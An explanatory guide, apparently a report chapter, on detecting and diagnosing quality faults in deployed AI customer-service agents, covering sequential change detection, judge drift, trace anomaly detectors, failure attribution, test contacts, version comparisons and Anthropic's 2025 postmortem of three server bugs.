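A single series of bets that starts on the agent's first day would have lost nearly all its money by the time a fault appeared months later. An e-detector avoids this by starting a new series at every contact. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that tracks the largest sum held by any series. In the retailer's example, this sum is the CUSUM without its logarithm. Raising an alarm when it reaches M euros guarantees an average of at least M observations between false alarms, which is the rule used above to set h.

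The advantage of the betting approach is that the bettor can change the size of each bet in response to earlier results, so the operator doesn't have to settle on 6% in advance. The bets can also use scores between 0 and 1 instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, without assuming a particular distribution. The guarantee still depends on knowing how a healthy agent behaves. If the healthy error rate is 2.5%, bets that break even at 2% will make money from a healthy agent.

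Zhou and colleagues extended the method to cases where the operator has only a sample of healthy data. In their experiments, as few as 30 examples controlled false alarms adequately. On three real text and image datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, monitors that kept revising their bets detected changes sooner than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm rate.

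Statisticians are also beginning to advocate such methods for language models in general. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that operators should summarise each interaction as a score and watch for a lasting shift in the scores, which could come from the model, the document search, the tools or the users. She does not test this approach in the article.

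### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

If a language model does the grading, a rise in flagged contacts may come from the judge. Suppose an update to the retailer's judge raises the share of good contacts it wrongly flags from 5% to 8%. A healthy agent would then look like agent 17 with its outdated policy. All 40 charts would start to rise, and the retailer might search for a fault in its agents when only the judge had changed.

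Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a way to tell whether the monitored system or the judge scoring it has changed. A cheap judge scores every item the system produces, and a stronger judge scores a sample. Li adds 200 fixed "anchor" items that people have already graded. After every five new items, the current strong judge rescores one anchor. A change in the monitored system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

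One e-process monitors the product's scores and another monitors the anchors. If only the product's alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the product's alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product's alarm first.

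Li used two public datasets with human ratings, one of answers by AI assistants and the other of summaries. For each condition, Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change at item 300. For comparison, Li also monitored the gap on the anchors by repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window of recent results. This test, which Li calls the industry standard, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged answer streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams. The e-process did so on 3% of both.

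To simulate an unannounced update, Li replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The anchors revealed the switch in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically about 500 items after it happened. Page–Hinkley, a test similar to the CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the switch in only 8% and 40% of streams. These low detection rates may be partly due to its settings, since a CUSUM is also poor at detecting changes smaller than the one it was designed to find.

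The generous judge could not have made the product look worse, so it was an easy test of whether the method could identify the right cause. Li therefore also gave the original judge stricter instructions. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 10 of 120 streams of answers and in none of 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams the product had also become worse, and the method counts "judge" as the right verdict there. An operator that gets this verdict still has to check the agent after correcting the judge.

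Using too few anchors can make the results misleading. In a test with an artificial change to the judge, Li cut the set to 50 anchors, scored one every 20 items, and shortened the waiting period to 50 items. The method then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries. Even with the full set, it correctly identified a real decline in the product in only 41 of 60 streams of answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries, and missed most of the others.

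These results come from one researcher, who used short texts and artificial declines in quality. Refund conversations may be harder to grade consistently. Because the anchors form a single pool, the method is also less likely to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic. But at the $0.019 per trace that Sharma and colleagues' judge cost, the retailer could have its judge grade 200 anchor contacts every night for about $4. The set should include plenty of contacts with serious errors, so that the retailer can detect a fall in the judge's catch rate as well as a rise in false flags.

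Anchors cannot reveal every loss of accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to disagree with human graders because the cases have changed. If the retailer starts selling furniture, its judge may misgrade disputes about assembly while still grading 200 old contacts about clothes correctly. People therefore need to keep grading new contacts too. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that staff check each week against about 300 freshly graded samples, with extra weight on newer items.

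### When every agent gets worse together

Comparing agents with each other does not reveal a fault that worsens them all by the same amount. If a shared fault raised the error rate of all 40 agents to 6%, the fleet average would also be 6%, and every agent would sit near the centre of the funnel plot. A fault in only some agents also raises the average and the upper limit, which makes those agents harder to flag. If ten of the 40 rose to 6%, the average would be 3%, and the upper limit for 100 graded contacts would rise from 6.2% to 8.1%.

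The retailer can reduce this problem by setting the centre line at the error rate from a period when people had checked that the agents were working properly. The agents' own CUSUMs would also rise, and an extra chart for the whole fleet would raise an alarm even sooner. At 20,000 contacts a day, the fleet reaches the 540 contacts needed for an alarm in about 40 minutes, if grading keeps up. But neither comparison will find a fault that every agent has had since the first day, because the agents will match both each other and their own past.

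## Finding unusual behaviour and the step at fault in the records

Error-rate alarms depend on grades, which may arrive late or come from a judge that makes mistakes. Traces are available as soon as a session ends, and even ungraded traces can show that an agent has started to behave differently. They can also help an engineer find the step at fault in a bad contact.

### Signals that need no grades

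Counts of actions are the simplest signal. Suppose 40 of agent 17's 500 daily contacts (8%) normally end in a refund, and two of those refunds include the delivery charge because the goods were faulty. Also suppose the outdated policy causes 20 extra errors a day: eight wrongly refused refunds, eight wrongly refunded delivery charges, and four false statements about the return period.

The refusals cut the daily number of refunds from 40 to 32. The standard deviation is about six, so one such day is weak evidence of a fault. Over a week, though, the agent pays 224 refunds instead of 280, which is 3.5 standard deviations below normal. Refunded delivery charges provide much stronger evidence, because they rise from two to ten on the first day, which would happen by chance about once in 20,000 days. The four false statements affect neither count.

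Delivery charges are a good signal here because the fault changed the rule about them, but the retailer would have to be counting them before it knew about the fault. Other faults produce different signals. Retries rise when a tool keeps failing. Handovers to staff fall when an edit deletes the instruction to send injury complaints to a person. A payment with no order lookup before it suggests that the agent is skipping a check.

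Session length is harder to interpret. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that in simulated customer service, failed airline sessions tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail sessions were slightly shorter. An operator therefore has to learn the normal length for each queue separately.

### How a detector learns what is normal

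A detector combines several signals into one score. The operator first collects traces from a period when people had checked the agent's work, and calculates the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each signal. A new trace then gets the score

score = (x₁ − mean₁) / SD₁ + (x₂ − mean₂) / SD₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are its signals, each arranged so that a larger value is more suspicious. Suppose refund sessions normally take five model calls with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.2 retries with a standard deviation of 0.5. A session with eight calls and two retries scores 2 + 3.6, or 5.6. If the operator sets the threshold at the score that 5% of the checked traces exceed, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of normal traces.

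Naagarajan and Streif add signals together in this way, weighting them equally. They measure the combined score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed session scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Using labelled failures to choose the weights raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862.

This kind of detector is a normal-only method, because it learns only from good traces. Supervised methods also learn from traces that people have labelled as faulty. Unsupervised methods use no labels and look for traces that resemble few others. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, using traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They described each trace by 16 features, such as the number of steps, the tools used, the amount of text and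 the time taken.

The best supervised method, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It classified 98% of the stock-market traces and 95% of the writing traces correctly. SVDD, a normal-only method that draws a boundary around the good traces, was correct on 96% and 90%. K-means, an unsupervised method that sorts traces into clusters, was correct on 85% and 83%. Good traces are much easier to collect than labelled faulty ones, so an operator might reasonably accept SVDD's slightly lower accuracy.

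*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal traces which tools usually follow which, and splits each trace into short recurring sequences. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that pain in the knee or arm leads to a referral to orthopaedics. The system flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

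Its developers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchasing requests. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are abnormal) with the share of abnormal traces caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best F1 was 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. The same language models scored only 0.850 and 0.648 when they judged the traces directly.

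### Why most flags are false

These scores don't show how many flags would be right at the retailer, where errors are much rarer than in the tests. A detector as accurate as the retailer's judge would catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of good contacts. On a normal day, it would flag 8 of agent 17's faulty contacts and about 25 good ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

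In both of Pathak and colleagues' datasets, over 60% of the traces were anomalous. The published TraceAegis scores are consistent with a test set that was half abnormal. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flags a normal trace, calculated from those scores, and what share of its flags would be right if 2% of traces were faulty. For Naagarajan and Streif's detector, the figures are derived from the precision they report at failure rates of 5% and 1%.

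| Detector | Learns from | Tested on | Faulty traces caught | Normal traces wrongly flagged | Right flags if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and faulty traces | Stock-market assistant | 97% | 0.4% | 84% |
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and faulty traces | Writing assistant | 99% | 12% | 14% |
| SVDD | Normal traces | Stock-market assistant | 96% | 3% | 37% |
| SVDD | Normal traces | Writing assistant | 98% | 24% | 8% |
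| K-means | Unlabelled traces | Stock-market assistant | 95% | 31% | 6% |
| K-means | Unlabelled traces | Writing assistant | 81% | 14% | 10% |
| TraceAegis | Normal traces | Clinic agent | 96% | 3% | 37% |
| TraceAegis | Normal traces | Purchasing agent | 93% | 6% | 24% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Successful sessions | Simulated airline and retail service | 63% | 10% | 11% |

The 84% is very uncertain because it depends on a single false flag among 271 normal traces. On the writing assistant, the same method raised six false flags among only 49 normal traces and would be right 14% of the time.

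A detector can save work even if most of its flags are false. If a quarter of the flagged contacts contain serious errors, reviewers who read 200 of them a day will find about 50 errors, compared with about four in 200 contacts chosen at random. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that operators use such a detector to decide what people review first, not to replace review.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

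A trace can be unusual because the customer did something unusual. If a customer returns three orders at once, the agent has to look up all three, and if a customer keeps changing her mind, the session runs long. A detector trained on few such sessions will flag them even if the agent handled everything correctly.

Labelling traces as Pathak and colleagues did would lead to the same mistake. They counted a trace as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, if the trace left the path an expert expected, or if it recorded a technical error. Three correct order lookups would count as a failure. This definition probably also makes the detectors look better than they are, because the features they relied on most included the number of tool calls and steps, which partly determines the label.

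An error can also look like ordinary work. When agent 17 refuses the man with the coat, it searches the policy, looks up the order and replies, taking the same steps in the same order as it would for a customer whose return really was too late. The anomalies that Pathak and colleagues' detectors missed were mostly short traces that closely resembled normal ones, with no repeated calls or technical errors.

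A detector is more likely to find unusual behaviour if it reads the contents of the tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studied a somewhat different problem, recognising sessions that had been tampered with. Detectors given only tool names and similar outward details reached an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with over 0.89 for detectors also given the text going into and out of the tools.

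At the retailer, a method like TraceAegis might learn that a refund for unwanted goods equals the price of the goods, and so flag agent 17's refunds of the delivery charge. But this would work only if it learned from normal traces produced after the policy changed in the spring. If it learned from last year's traces, it would treat the old policy as normal and flag the 39 agents applying the new one.

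Naagarajan and Streif instead used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it chooses its next action. A detector that measured how far these were from their usual values reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for a detector based on the transcript's length and 0.551 for one based on a comparison of its wording. When they removed every failure in which a tool had returned an error, the activation detector's AUROC fell to 0.624. The agent was also a small model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 sessions, and operators that rent a model usually can't see its activations.

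### Detectors that failed on new data

Nearly all these results come from generated traces. The test closest to production was a trial of TraceAegis at a technology company, where testers took a system in regular use and planted 140 sequences designed to break the normal order or conditions of its work. TraceAegis caught 132 of them, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate with that result. None of the tests measured how well a detector finds faults that arise on their own in live customer service.

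Results from simulations may not carry over to real customers. Naagarajan and Streif's comparison of wording had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customers, and 0.547 when a different model did. Zavrak found that if the same tasks appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can learn to recognise the tasks instead of the faults. In one comparison, this overlap raised the AUROC by 26 percentage points. An operator should therefore test a detector on kinds of request absent from its training data.

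Zavrak also cites an earlier classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign ones. At that rate, it would raise about 327 false flags a day for agent 17.

A detector can also fail when the operator changes the model. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had models track budgets, stock and similar quantities through 100-turn dialogues. In some dialogues, the questions became harder partway through. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini for detecting the resulting loss of accuracy, then applied them unchanged to two other models.

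A CUSUM that monitored accuracy, which requires the correct answers, detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another rule needed no correct answers because it checked whether consecutive steps in the model's reasoning contradicted each other. With Llama, it gave a signal in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a change, but also in 6 of the 12 without one. With Gemma, it gave a signal in 16 of the 18 with a change and 3 of the 12 without one.

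Şenol also found that a model can become more consistent as it becomes less accurate. When GPT-4o-mini worked from the full conversation, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% near the end. Over the same period, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an operator watching for erratic replies would have seen an improvement. A model that has adopted a wrong figure can reason from it in much the same words each time.

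Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little information. For n independent answers, Şenol gives the smallest fall in accuracy that a simple alarm can reliably detect as

smallest fall = (1.64 × SD before + 0.84 × SD after) / √n

where each SD is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy is normally 80%, 20 answers from one dialogue can reveal a fall of about 24 percentage points. Pooling the same number from each of six dialogues reduces this to 10 points, and pooling 18 dialogues reduces it to 5.

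Most customer contacts are much shorter than 100 turns, so an operator should pool an agent's sessions instead of looking for a decline within each one. In Şenol's experiment, pooling six dialogues let the CUSUM detect every kind of change in both models. But only four pooled groups had no change, and one of them set off a false alarm, so the experiment can't show that the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

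### When several agents handle one contact

Once someone has found a bad contact, they need to find the step that went wrong, which is harder when several agents share the work. Suppose the retailer tries a new arrangement in which a router sorts requests, a policy agent finds the rules, and a refund agent pays. A customer writes that the sole of a boot has split. The boots cost €90 and delivery cost €5, and the retailer refunds both when goods are faulty.

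1. The router labels the case "unwanted goods".
2. The policy agent searches for the rules on unwanted goods.
3. The policy agent tells the refund agent to refund the price but not the delivery charge.
4. The refund agent looks up the order.
5. The refund agent pays €90.
6. The refund agent tells the customer that her refund is complete.

The mistake becomes visible at step 5, although the refund agent followed its instructions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the step where a failure appears may only be a consequence of an earlier error.

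Most later work follows the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. An error in a failed contact is decisive if the contact would have succeeded had that step been correct, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps following from the correction. Several steps may meet this condition. Here, a correct payment of €95 at step 5 would also have made the contact succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the earliest, which is the router's label at step 1.

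Sometimes the repair is needed somewhere other than the decisive step. If the router had been right and the policy agent had retrieved an outdated document, the decisive step would have been the search, but the document store would have needed the repair. The engineer would still need the document version from the trace to find this fault.

### How well software finds the step

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether a language model could find decisive errors. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions through tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Three experts spent over 80 hours labelling the agent and step at fault, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

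Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the record to the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole record at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, with 14.2%. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because a guess with the wrong step can still have the right agent.

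Accuracy fell as the records grew longer, and was close to zero for identifying the exact step at fault in records of 93 to 130 steps. Customer-service records are usually much shorter, so accuracy should be higher for them.

Later methods do better. AgenTracer is a small model trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *StepFinder* (2026) describes two others, RAFFLES and ECHO. In RAFFLES, one component proposes the faulty step and others check the proposal. ECHO organises a long record into levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses.

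Naagarajan and Streif list published results for Who&When. The best step accuracy is 52% for the systems assembled by software and 28% for the one designed by people, up from 25.5% and 8.8% in the original study. Even the newest methods therefore name the wrong step in about half the cases or more.

Naagarajan and Streif also show how misleading such percentages can be. In three of their sets of simulated airline and retail failures, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the records, was right between 67% and 96% of the time. Most of those agents had failed by giving up too early. No single action had made the right result impossible, so by convention the label marked the point where the agent gave up. On Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time for the human-designed system, compared with 8.8% in the original study. The best later methods still clearly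 outperform such rules, so they do get some information from the records.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a supervised detector trained to find both faulty traces and the faulty step in each. To train it, they took about 32,000 successful traces, planted an error in a copy of each, and had a language model continue from the error. The errors included wrong tool calls, needless loops, and carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished. Because they chose where to plant each error, they knew the faulty step without labelling it by hand.

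They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on most of these pairs and tested it on the rest. It caught 82% of the faulty traces, and 83% of the traces it flagged were faulty. It identified the exact step and roughly described the error in 54% of cases, compared with under 10% for untrained models of similar size. On a type of task missing from its training data, it did so in 38% of cases, compared with 53% for a version trained on that type. Planted errors are probably easier to locate than real ones. Half of the test traces contained a planted error, so TrajAD's precision would be much lower at the retailer, where faulty traces are rarer.

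*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a method that needs no labelled failures, which take a lot of work to produce. OAT learns how successful traces develop from one step to the next and flags the steps that depart most from that pattern. After training on only 100 successful traces, it beat prompted models, including GPT-5, by 20% in F1 on familiar data and 7% on unfamiliar data, and it was at least 200 times faster. Because failures often result from several errors together, OAT identifies all the steps that contributed instead of a single decisive one, so its percentages are not comparable with those for Who&When.

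An operator with many similar failures can find the common fault without diagnosing every failure correctly. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent in the human-designed system caused the most failures. If a method names the right step half the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other five steps, then in 20 contacts with the same fault it would name the right step about ten times and each of the others about twice. But if the method tends to name the last step in uncertain cases, its mistakes will be concentrated on that step, and more contacts will not help.

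### Replaying a contact with one step corrected

An engineer can test a suspected step by running the contact again with that step corrected. For the boots, the engineer restores a copy of the order system to its state before the contact, changes the router's label to "faulty goods", and lets the other two agents continue. If the replay ends with a refund of €95, the label may have caused the error. The engineer has to use a copy because a replay on the real system would pay the customer again. When the engineer tests a later step, the software supplies the recorded results of every step before it.

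One successful replay is weak evidence, because the agents might have succeeded without the correction. Suppose they refund €95 in four reruns out of ten with the wrong label still in place, perhaps because the policy agent sometimes notices the split sole. A single corrected run would then have had a 40% chance of success even if the correction made no difference.

The engineer should therefore run both versions several times. If the correction made no difference, a result as strong as nine successes in ten with it and four in ten without it would occur only about 3% of the time. With three runs of each version, three successes against one would occur 20% of the time. Testing all six steps with ten runs of each version takes 120 runs, which is reasonable for one puzzling contact but not for every bad one.

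Replay also has practical limits. Yeh and colleagues point out that it needs an environment that can restart from any step, and that the tester may not know what the correct action would have been. In customer service, the corrected agent may also ask a new question, and the trace won't contain the customer's answer. A language model can play the customer, but its replies will vary too.

Naagarajan and Streif avoid this variation by not running the agent again. After each step of a failed session, their software applies the correct tool calls to a fresh copy of the database and checks whether they can still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the agent's first change after which those calls can no longer produce that state.

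This test found a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks with the same agent. With GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, the share was 63% for retail and 87% for telecom, so the test is much more useful for some agents and tasks than for others. It would find nothing in the case of the man with the coat, because the retailer could still pay his refund. It also can't identify a bad instruction or document that affects several steps. Replacing the whole component is a better test for those faults.

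## Faults that every agent shares

If the retailer's document store starts returning last year's refund policy to all 40 agents, the chart for the whole fleet should raise an alarm, but it won't show which component is at fault. To find that component, the operator can compare the agents' answers with answers it knows to be right, the current versions with the previous ones, and contacts that used a component with contacts that didn't.

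### Test contacts with known answers

The retailer can test the agents by creating fictional customers in its real order system, with delivery dates and prices that make the correct refund clear. Software writes to the agents as these customers day and night, then compares the reply and the order record with the correct answer. If the answer is an amount or a date, the comparison needs no judge, and the result arrives within minutes.

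The tests have to use the same servers, documents and tools as customer contacts, because a separate test copy of an agent may not have the fault. Refunds made during tests go to a test card. A mark hidden from the agent in each test's trace keeps the tests out of the customer error rate.

Suppose a fault affects a share f of contacts and always causes an error that the software recognises, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, the retailer needs

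(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Finding a fault that affects 0.8% of contacts takes 373 tests, and finding one that affects 16% takes 18. Dividing 3 by the fraction of contacts affected gives nearly the same numbers.

Sending 373 tests a day, or about one every four minutes, adds less than 2% to the retailer's 20,000 daily contacts. If 0.8% of tests fail, the first failure would come after 125 tests on average, or about eight hours. If 16% fail, it would come after about 24 minutes.

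### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A fault in the document about damaged goods will never appear in 373 copies of a question about delivery times, and rewording the question doesn't help much if every version leads to the same document. As with agents that share a model, the effective number of tests can be far below the actual number. Requests in the same session may not be independent either, because some providers keep a session on the server that handled its first request. In that case, 373 requests spread over 20 long sessions are equivalent to about 20 tests, which have a 15% chance of revealing a fault that affects 0.8% of sessions.

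Some faults affect only certain customers. If a fault causes errors in 16% of contacts in two of the retailer's 40 equally busy markets, it affects 0.8% of contacts overall. The retailer would need 373 tests spread across all markets, or 18 in those two. If it sent no tests there, it would never find the fault. A fault may also affect only customers with notes from earlier contacts, or only those who phone instead of typing, so the fictional customers should be as varied as the real ones.

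The software may also miss errors. If it catches only half of them, the number of tests needed at 0.8% doubles to about 750. If the answer key contains the same outdated policy as the document store, no number of tests will be enough.

Finally, a single failure is informative only if healthy agents almost never fail the test. Suppose healthy agents fail 2% of the tests and the fault raises this rate to 2.8%. In 373 tests, the expected number of failures rises only from about 7 to 10, which could easily be due to chance. The retailer would need about 3,900 tests for a 95% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Requests that healthy agents handle correctly nearly every time make better tests.

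### Keeping some customers on the previous version

The retailer can also leave a random 5% of customers on the previous versions of the model, instructions and tools. That group has 1,000 contacts a day and, at a 2% error rate, should produce about 20 serious errors. If its rate stays at 2% while everyone else's rises to 6%, the cause is probably a difference between the groups. If both rates rise, the cause is something they share, such as the order system, the provider's servers, the judge or a change in what customers ask for.

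A daily error rate based on 1,000 contacts has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise of four points is obvious within a day. The retailer would need about five days of grades to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a point.

The comparison group can't keep the old version of everything. When the retailer changes its refund terms, it must offer the new terms to all customers, so both groups need the new policy document. The retailer can use test contacts to compare the old and new documents instead.

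Sending the same test contacts to both versions also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 tests go to each version. Only the old version is right on 27 tests, and only the new version is right on 12. The other 961 give the same result on both, so they don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 39 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur about 1.2% of the time. An analyst who compared only the two totals, say 94% and 92.5%, as if they were independent would calculate a probability of about 9% and might dismiss the difference.

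This method is a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that engineers had altered to run more cheaply. The researchers first made changes that should have had no effect, such as rerunning the same model or moving it to different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of about 25,000 benchmark results still flipped between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences. An operator should therefore expect some test results to flip even when nothing important has changed.

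The test also detected small declines. Storing part of a 70-billion-parameter model's working memory at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on about 20,000 questions. This decline was significant at the 5% level under two of the three methods of combining results across benchmarks. An operator with fewer test cases can reliably detect only larger declines. With 1,000 cases, 3% of which flip between correct and incorrect, accuracy must fall by about 1.4 percentage points for the operator to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

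Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on about 12,000 questions, and 5,604 never flipped. Removing those cut the test set almost in half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two altered versions. An operator therefore needs two sets of test contacts. Requests that a healthy agent always handles correctly are best for the round-the-clock checks, and requests near the limit of the agent's ability are best for comparing versions.

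### Matching the start of a fault to a change

The last time the CUSUM score was at zero before the alarm is a rough estimate of when the fault began. The operator can then list everything that changed around that time, including documents, instructions, tools, permissions, the judge and anything the provider has announced. On 27 October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation of a "potential issue" affecting three ways of calling the model. Such an early notice gives a time and a model name, but not yet a cause.

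A change that coincides with the start of the errors is weak evidence of their cause if changes are frequent. If the retailer makes ten changes a week, it makes 1.4 on an average day. The change that started the errors may also be harmless in itself, because a defect can affect very few contacts for weeks until a routine change sends more traffic to it, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

### Splitting the errors by component

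If some contacts used a component and others didn't, comparing their error rates can show whether the component is at fault. For example, if the fleet's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, or 600 errors a day, the retailer can split those errors by the versions and regions in its records.

| Group | Contacts | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tool, version 12 | 15,000 | 300 | 2% |
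| Order tool, version 13 | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |
| Servers in Western Europe | 12,000 | 360 | 3% |
| Servers elsewhere | 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| Model version of 3 March | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |

Version 13 of the order tool is clearly the most likely cause, because it has more errors per contact. Each version had 300 errors, so an engineer who compared only the totals would miss the difference. Comparing errors by model version doesn't help, because every contact used the same one.

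Version 13 might not be the cause of the 6% error rate. If the retailer had installed it first in its returns queues, where many contacts involve refunds, the expected error rate there would be about 5% even if the version had no fault. The retailer should compare refund contacts on version 13 with refund contacts on version 12. A document can also be linked to a high error rate because agents use it for difficult requests. To check this, the retailer can compare the error rate for contacts that used the document with the rate for similar contacts before the document changed.

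An operator that rents its model can group errors by region or by the cloud company hosting the model. It can also send the provider the request numbers from a batch of bad contacts and ask whether the same machines handled them.

### Restoring one component at a time

To confirm that a suspect component is causing the errors, the operator restores its previous version, leaves everything else unchanged, and repeats the tests. The operator then puts the suspect version back on a test copy to see whether the errors return. The operator needs about 300 graded contacts with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 2% rate. When customers are losing money, the operator may have to restore the previous version of everything at once and look for the cause afterwards.

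If many changes could have caused the errors and their order is known, the operator can halve the list with each test. With 16 changes since the last good day, the operator first restores the system to its state after the eighth. If the errors disappear, one of the later eight changes is responsible, and three more tests identify it. This works only if a single change caused the errors and old versions of the components can still run together.

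Two faults at once can mislead either method. Suppose an outdated document and a broken tool each add three percentage points to a normal error rate of 2%. Restoring the document reduces the rate from 8% to 5%. An engineer who expected it to return to 2% might decide that the document was fine, put the bad version back, and later dismiss the tool for the same reason. The operator should keep any restoration that clearly reduces errors and continue looking for other faults.

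Engineers can test an agent's instructions by removing one line at a time, a method called ablation. Suppose removing a bad line raises the success rate by three points and changes the outcome of 6% of contacts. A test of about 400 contacts would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, so testing 40 lines would take 16,000 runs. At a 5% significance level, about two harmless lines would also appear bad by chance, so the operator should retest any line that appears bad.

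### Three server bugs at Anthropic, August to September 2025

The servers that run Anthropic's Claude models had three overlapping faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the dates, but it lists both 25 and 26 August as the start of one fault, a compiler bug.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Removed from Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, complete by 16 September |
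| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing bug sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that handled much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

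Routing was also "sticky", meaning that if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

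The compiler bug affected the step that selects the most probable next fragments of a reply, where a fast, approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

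Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not start investigating until late August. Before releasing changes, it normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried the changes on small groups. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

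Test contacts would probably have worked well for finding the corrupted output, because Thai characters in an English reply are easy to recognise. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Misrouted requests were harder to recognise, so finding that bug would take at least 373 tests. Anthropic also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its users reach.

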